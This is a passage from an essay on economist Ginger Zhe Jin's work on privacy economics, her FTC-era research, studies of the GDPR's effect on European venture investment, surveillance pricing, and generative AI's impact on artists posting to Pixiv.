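Doubts about Jin's kind of economics have continued since Khan left the agency. In a June 2026 speech, *What Should Economics Do in Antitrust?*, Graulich (2026), chief of staff to Republican commissioner Mark Meador, argued that a focus on prices and output "mistakes a symptom for the violation." He wants economists to start with what a company did and ask whom it constrained and what alternatives they had. Jin, by contrast, would start with the likely benefits and costs of the agency's own action.

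### Briefs in two Google cases

Both friend-of-the-court briefs that Jin joined probably supported Google. In *Gonzalez v. Google*, the family of a woman killed in the 2015 Paris terrorist attacks argued that YouTube had helped the Islamic State by recommending its videos. Google replied that a 1996 law, Section 230, protects websites from liability for what their users post. Jin's brief was filed in January 2023, when briefs supporting Google were due. That May, the Supreme Court sent the case back to a lower court without deciding what Section 230 covers, because the family's underlying claim seemed too weak to succeed.

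In the other case, a jury had found that Google illegally monopolized the distribution of apps on Android phones, and a judge had ordered it to open its app store to competitors. Google appealed. Jin's brief dates from December 2024, the month when briefs supporting Google and briefs supporting neither side were due. In July 2025 the appeals court upheld both the verdict and the order.

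## How data and privacy became a research subject

Jin studied online markets, including baseball card auctions and the lending website Prosper.com, long before she joined the FTC, but she had not worked on what companies do with the personal data they collect. Her CV lists no publications on privacy or data security before the bureau's December 2016 annual review, which discussed the Wyndham hotel breaches.

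### From FTC cases to research

By then, people who follow the agency already linked her with the subject. In October 2016, the FTCWatch newsletter profile *Jin brings consumer protection savvy, online privacy focus* (MLex, 2016) predicted that the FTC would need new economic research on big data, data breaches and internet-connected devices. Three months later, *The Missing Role of Economics in FTC Privacy Policy* (Cooper and Wright, 2017) compared privacy enforcement to antitrust in the 1970s, before economists transformed that field. Wright was the former commissioner who had questioned the bureau's independence.

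In July 2017, the month she left, Jin and the FTC economist Andrew Stivers offered an economic basis for the agency's work on privacy. *Protecting Consumers in Privacy and Data Security* distinguishes between the outcome (how far a person's information actually travels) and the process (who gets to decide). People want different outcomes. One shopper will happily let a store share records of her purchases in return for coupons, and another won't, but both want some control. Jin and Stivers therefore think the government should make sure that people can choose and that sellers honor the choice, rather than impose the amount of privacy officials think best.

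Jin continued to work on data and privacy after she left the FTC. She took part in an NBER conference on AI in September 2017. From December 2017 to August 2018 she held a George Mason University fellowship to study, with Yi Cao, how companies disclose data breaches in their financial filings. In November 2018 she gave the opening keynote at an FTC hearing on competition and consumer protection, and released her first study of European privacy law. Her undergraduate course on the economics of big data, which also teaches Python programming, began in spring 2021.

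Jin's job at the FTC probably led her to study data and privacy. The best evidence is what she told the agency's *Informational Injury Workshop* in December 2017. She said she had "done little research in this area" before joining the FTC, and that its privacy and data security cases had prompted her to think about it a lot. She might have taken up the subject anyway, since she already studied online markets and information asymmetry, and more economists were starting to study privacy at the time.

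### The argument of the 2019 chapter

Jin's fullest account of the problem is *Artificial Intelligence and Consumer Privacy* (2019), which came out of the AI conference. The paper begins with the early 1980s, when economists thought of privacy as hiding something within a single deal, as when a borrower conceals a bad credit score. In that setting, less privacy can be good because a lender who knows more can make a better match.

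Stores now keep customers' data after a sale is over. A shopper who gives a store her address and card number knows less than the store does about what will happen to that data, and neither knows what future technology will make possible. If shoppers can't tell which stores are careful with data, being careful doesn't win customers. Los Angeles restaurants had the same problem with clean kitchens before hygiene grade cards were introduced.

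A company can use or sell the data it collects, while the customer suffers if a criminal gets hold of it. She has probably given the same details to hundreds of companies, so she can rarely show which one lost them. In 2015, for example, criminals got into about 100,000 taxpayer accounts at the US Internal Revenue Service. They passed its identity checks using Social Security numbers, addresses and other details, probably from earlier breaches elsewhere. Whoever lost those details probably did not pay for the damage.

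A company also cannot easily commit itself to behaving well. It can promise strict limits on data use when it collects the data and drop them later, because outsiders seldom see what it does. Even if someone finds out, courts often want evidence of concrete harm and of its link to the company.

Jin argues that companies collect too much data and protect it too little. One study she cites estimated that a typical cyber incident costs the affected company less than $200,000, or about 0.4 percent of annual revenue. A survey of companies found an average cost of $3.62 million per data breach. Neither figure includes most of what customers lose. In the Wyndham case, the FTC alleged more than $10.6 million in fraudulent charges, and the settlement required no payment.

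Competition only sometimes helps protect consumers' data. Samsung changed its privacy policy after an outcry over televisions that could transmit what people said in front of them. But a study of 75 websites found weaker password rules at some of the largest and most heavily attacked sites. Customers notice an annoying password rule right away but can't see the security it provides.

People also behave as if they care less about privacy than they say. Many will hand over personal data for a small reward such as a pizza, and in one survey only 11 percent of people affected by a breach stopped dealing with the company. Jin suggests they may value the immediate reward too highly, or may not know how to judge the risk. They may also assume that criminals already have their data, so that giving it to one more company adds little risk. If so, their behavior is weak evidence of how much they value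 privacy.

AI makes these problems worse by raising the value of data, which gives companies more reason to collect it, keep it and break their promises about it. AI could also help companies detect attacks and control who sees which data. Jin left open which effect would be larger.

### Counting risk as harm, and what to do about it

At the FTC workshop, Jin argued that regulators should count an increased risk as harm even if nobody has lost money yet. She said a factory whose pollution raises residents' risk of cancer should be held responsible before anyone falls ill. If regulators count only harm they can trace, she argued, companies will keep ignoring the risks they create. Her own data was in the breach at the credit bureau Equifax, and she said the time and money she spent freezing her account were a real loss, even though no thief had used her data.

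This is the same reasoning as in the bureau's hotel example, where customers overpaid because their risk of fraud was higher than they knew. Harm is still difficult to trace, since someone has to estimate how much risk one company added, which Jin called the hardest question. Lynn Langton of the Bureau of Justice Statistics told the same panel that identity theft was twice as common among people who had experienced a breach. That figure helps estimate the average risk but not the risk added by any one company, and people whose data gets breached may differ from others in how much they do online.

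In the chapter, Jin weighs four remedies and finds a serious problem with each. Direct regulation works for restaurants because everyone knows what temperature keeps food safe. It is much less clear that officials can judge whether a 20-character password is better than a login with two separate checks, or that they can keep a security rule up to date.

The FTC relied mainly on disclosure, but most people do not read privacy notices, and many companies that hold their data never deal with them directly. Jin had doubts about this approach, although her best-known study found that disclosure worked. Privacy notices are long documents that companies write about themselves, unlike the single-letter hygiene grades that inspectors gave restaurants in that study.

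Industry self-regulation draws on what companies know, but judging by history, they may not regulate themselves unless the government threatens to step in. The last option is to give people rights over their data, as the European Union does. Jin asks whether the data from a self-driving car would belong to the rider, the manufacturer, or the firms that supply its navigation and insurance. An inventor who needs permission from all of them may never build the product.

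Jin does not choose among the four. She wants companies to be more transparent about what they do with data, and she wants incentives that make them bear the risks they create, without slowing technology or breaking up companies merely because they are big. Her diagnosis is persuasive, but it leaves most of the policy question open.

Jin wrote most of the chapter in late 2017, before Europe's new privacy law took effect. The AI she had in mind mainly predicted what people would do or buy, and her example of its power was a program that plays the board game Go. At the time, scammers had to customize each convincing phishing email by hand. Jin warned that technology could let them mass-produce such emails, and language models have since made that easy.

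### What the GDPR did to venture investment

At the FTC workshop, the economist Catherine Tucker said her research had found that privacy rules were hardest on small companies and startups. Jin soon had a chance to test this on a large scale with the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which the European Union adopted in April 2016 and began enforcing on May 25, 2018. The regulation restricts how companies collect and use personal data, gives people rights to see, correct and erase their data, and allows fines of up to 4 percent of a company's global revenue.

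Startups could not be sure what counted as compliance, because courts had yet to test the rules. Many startups also depend on large platforms such as Google and Facebook, some of which announced their own compliance plans only around the time enforcement began. Investors had a new reason to prefer American startups to European ones.

*The Short-Run Effects of the General Data Protection Regulation* (*Marketing Science*, 2021), by Jian Jia, Jin and Liad Wagman, measures the regulation's effect on venture deals using two commercial databases, Crunchbase and VentureXpert. The data runs from January 2014 to April 2019, so it covers almost a year of enforcement.

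They used difference-in-differences, the method Jin had used on hospital admissions in Los Angeles. Suppose monthly deals fall from 100 to 85 in Europe and rise from 100 to 115 in the United States. If European deals would otherwise have grown as American ones did, there would have been 115 of them, so 85 is a shortfall of 26 percent, even though deals fell by only 15 percent. The estimate depends on the assumption that European and American deals would have grown alike.

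The GDPR reduced monthly investment deals in European tech ventures by an estimated 26.1 percent relative to the United States, according to the publisher's summary, INFORMS's *GDPR Has Dampened Investment in European Tech Ventures, Study Finds* (2021). A comparison with the rest of the world gave similar results. The reduction was about 31 percent for startups that rely more on data, 30.3 percent for those up to three years old and 34 percent for early-stage deals.

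Startups that sell to consumers, which tend to hold more personal data, lost deals after the law was adopted but before it was enforced. Those that sell to businesses lost deals only after enforcement began in May 2018. This pattern is easier to explain as an effect of the law than as a bad year for Europe, because the losses came first to the startups more exposed to it.

Advocates cited the study before it was published. In November 2018, the month of the first draft, ITIF's *Venture capital invested in EU technology firms has fallen* (2018) cited the draft for a drop of more than 50 percent since the GDPR took effect. The draft could have covered at most six months of enforcement, and the published study found larger effects in the first six months than in the next six.

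The comparison has two weaknesses. If the GDPR led investors to move money from Europe to the United States, the method counts that money twice, as a loss in Europe and a gain in the United States. The similar result for the rest of the world makes this less worrying. American startups with European customers must also follow the GDPR, so the law partly affected the comparison group, which would make the estimated effect too small.

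A larger limitation is that the study counts only deals and dollars, while a law meant to protect privacy should also be judged on privacy. Few researchers have tried to do that. *Mapping the Empirical Evidence of the GDPR (In-)Effectiveness* (2023), a systematic review, concludes that little has been or can be done to measure how far the law has met its stated aims. The review cites a finding that large websites cut their use of outside technology vendors in Europe by 15 percent. That could hurt the vendors but benefit visitors, because their data then reaches fewer companies.

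Jin's own chapter gives another reason for caution in interpreting the study. If companies collect too much data because other people bear the risk, a good privacy law should discourage some data-heavy businesses, but the study can't distinguish startups that would have misused data from those that would have made something useful and safe.

### Did the losses last?

*How Does Privacy Regulation Affect Transatlantic Venture Investment?* (Jia, Jin and colleagues, 2025), a follow-up with Jin's former student Mario Leccese, extended the data to the end of 2019 and examined which investors had pulled back. It covered 97,717 deals in 24 European countries and the United States. After enforcement began, European deals led by American investors fell by 20.6 percent relative to the comparison group, and the money invested in them fell by 13.2 percent. Deals led by European investors fell by 13 percent,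 but that estimate was only marginally significant.

European investors led most of the deals, so the two declines in deal numbers together imply an overall fall of about 15 percent, compared with 26 percent in the published study. The longer period probably explains part of the difference. For deals involving American investors, the reduction reached 26 percent in the first ten months and had eased to about 15 percent by the end of 2019. The loss therefore lasted at least a year and a half, but it was shrinking when the data ended, just before the pandemic.

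Jia and colleagues think distance matters because distant investors find it harder to check whether a startup complies with European law. The typical distance between a European startup and its lead investor shrank by about 14 percent. American investors also joined more deals as junior partners to European investors, who could check compliance. The size of this change is unclear because the paper gives it as both 37 percent and 37 percentage points, while the reported coefficient implies at most about 8 points.

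The estimate that Europe lost $1.58 billion a year in deals with American investors is also uncertain because it rests on another marginally significant result. The study counts Britain as part of Europe, and Britain was negotiating its exit from the EU at the time, which could also have put off American investors.

A revised version by Jin, Leccese and colleagues (2025), with Yongjang Kyle Seo in place of Jia, deals with some of this by comparing data-heavy industries with others on both sides of the Atlantic. The comparison removes any effect that was equal across all European startups, as Brexit's may roughly have been. Deals with American investors and no European ones still fell by 19.2 percent in the data-heavy European industries, relative to the others.

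This is the most convincing of the estimates, and it indicates that the GDPR probably drove away some American investment. But it covers only one kind of deal, and all these studies come from overlapping teams. The Data Catalyst Institute supported Jia and Wagman for the June 2025 version, and Jin was a consultant to Amazon when the first study came out.

### Personalized prices and AI art

In 2025, Jin, Wagman and another former student, Mengyi Zhong, published two articles on data policy. One covers the overlaps between rules for AI and rules for data. The other is about surveillance pricing, in which a company uses personal data to charge different customers different prices. It reviews the possible harms and possible solutions.

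Jin had argued in her 2019 chapter that such pricing could help or hurt consumers. Suppose four people would pay up to $10, $8, $7 and $5 for an app that costs nothing to supply. With a single price, the seller does best at $7 and sells to three of them. If the seller can tell from data only that the first two are richer, it does best by charging them $8 and the others $5. The richer two pay a dollar more, the third saves $2, and the fourth can now buy the app. With perfect data, the seller could charge each person the most they would pay, leaving none of them any gain from buying, though Jin noted that competition between sellers with the same data would limit this.

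Her work on AI has also moved beyond privacy. *Does Generative AI Crowd Out Human Creators?* (Kim, Jin and Lee, 2026) studies Pixiv, a website where artists post anime- and manga-style work, before and after the launch of a prominent image generator. Among established artists who did not adopt AI as their main tool, illustrators posted significantly less after the launch. Comic artists were less affected, probably because comics need a consistent style across pictures, which was hard to produce with the generator.

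Two findings suggest that competition from AI caused the decline in posts. Illustrations received fewer bookmarks after the launch, and illustrators cut back more if they drew characters from series that attracted many AI images, such as Pokémon. Those more exposed to AI also began to avoid tags common on AI images and to draw characters from a wider range of series. Kim and colleagues interpret drawing from more series as a way to spread the risk. The number of posts is an imperfect measure of the damage, because an artist who posts less may be earning less or may only be keeping more work off a crowded site.
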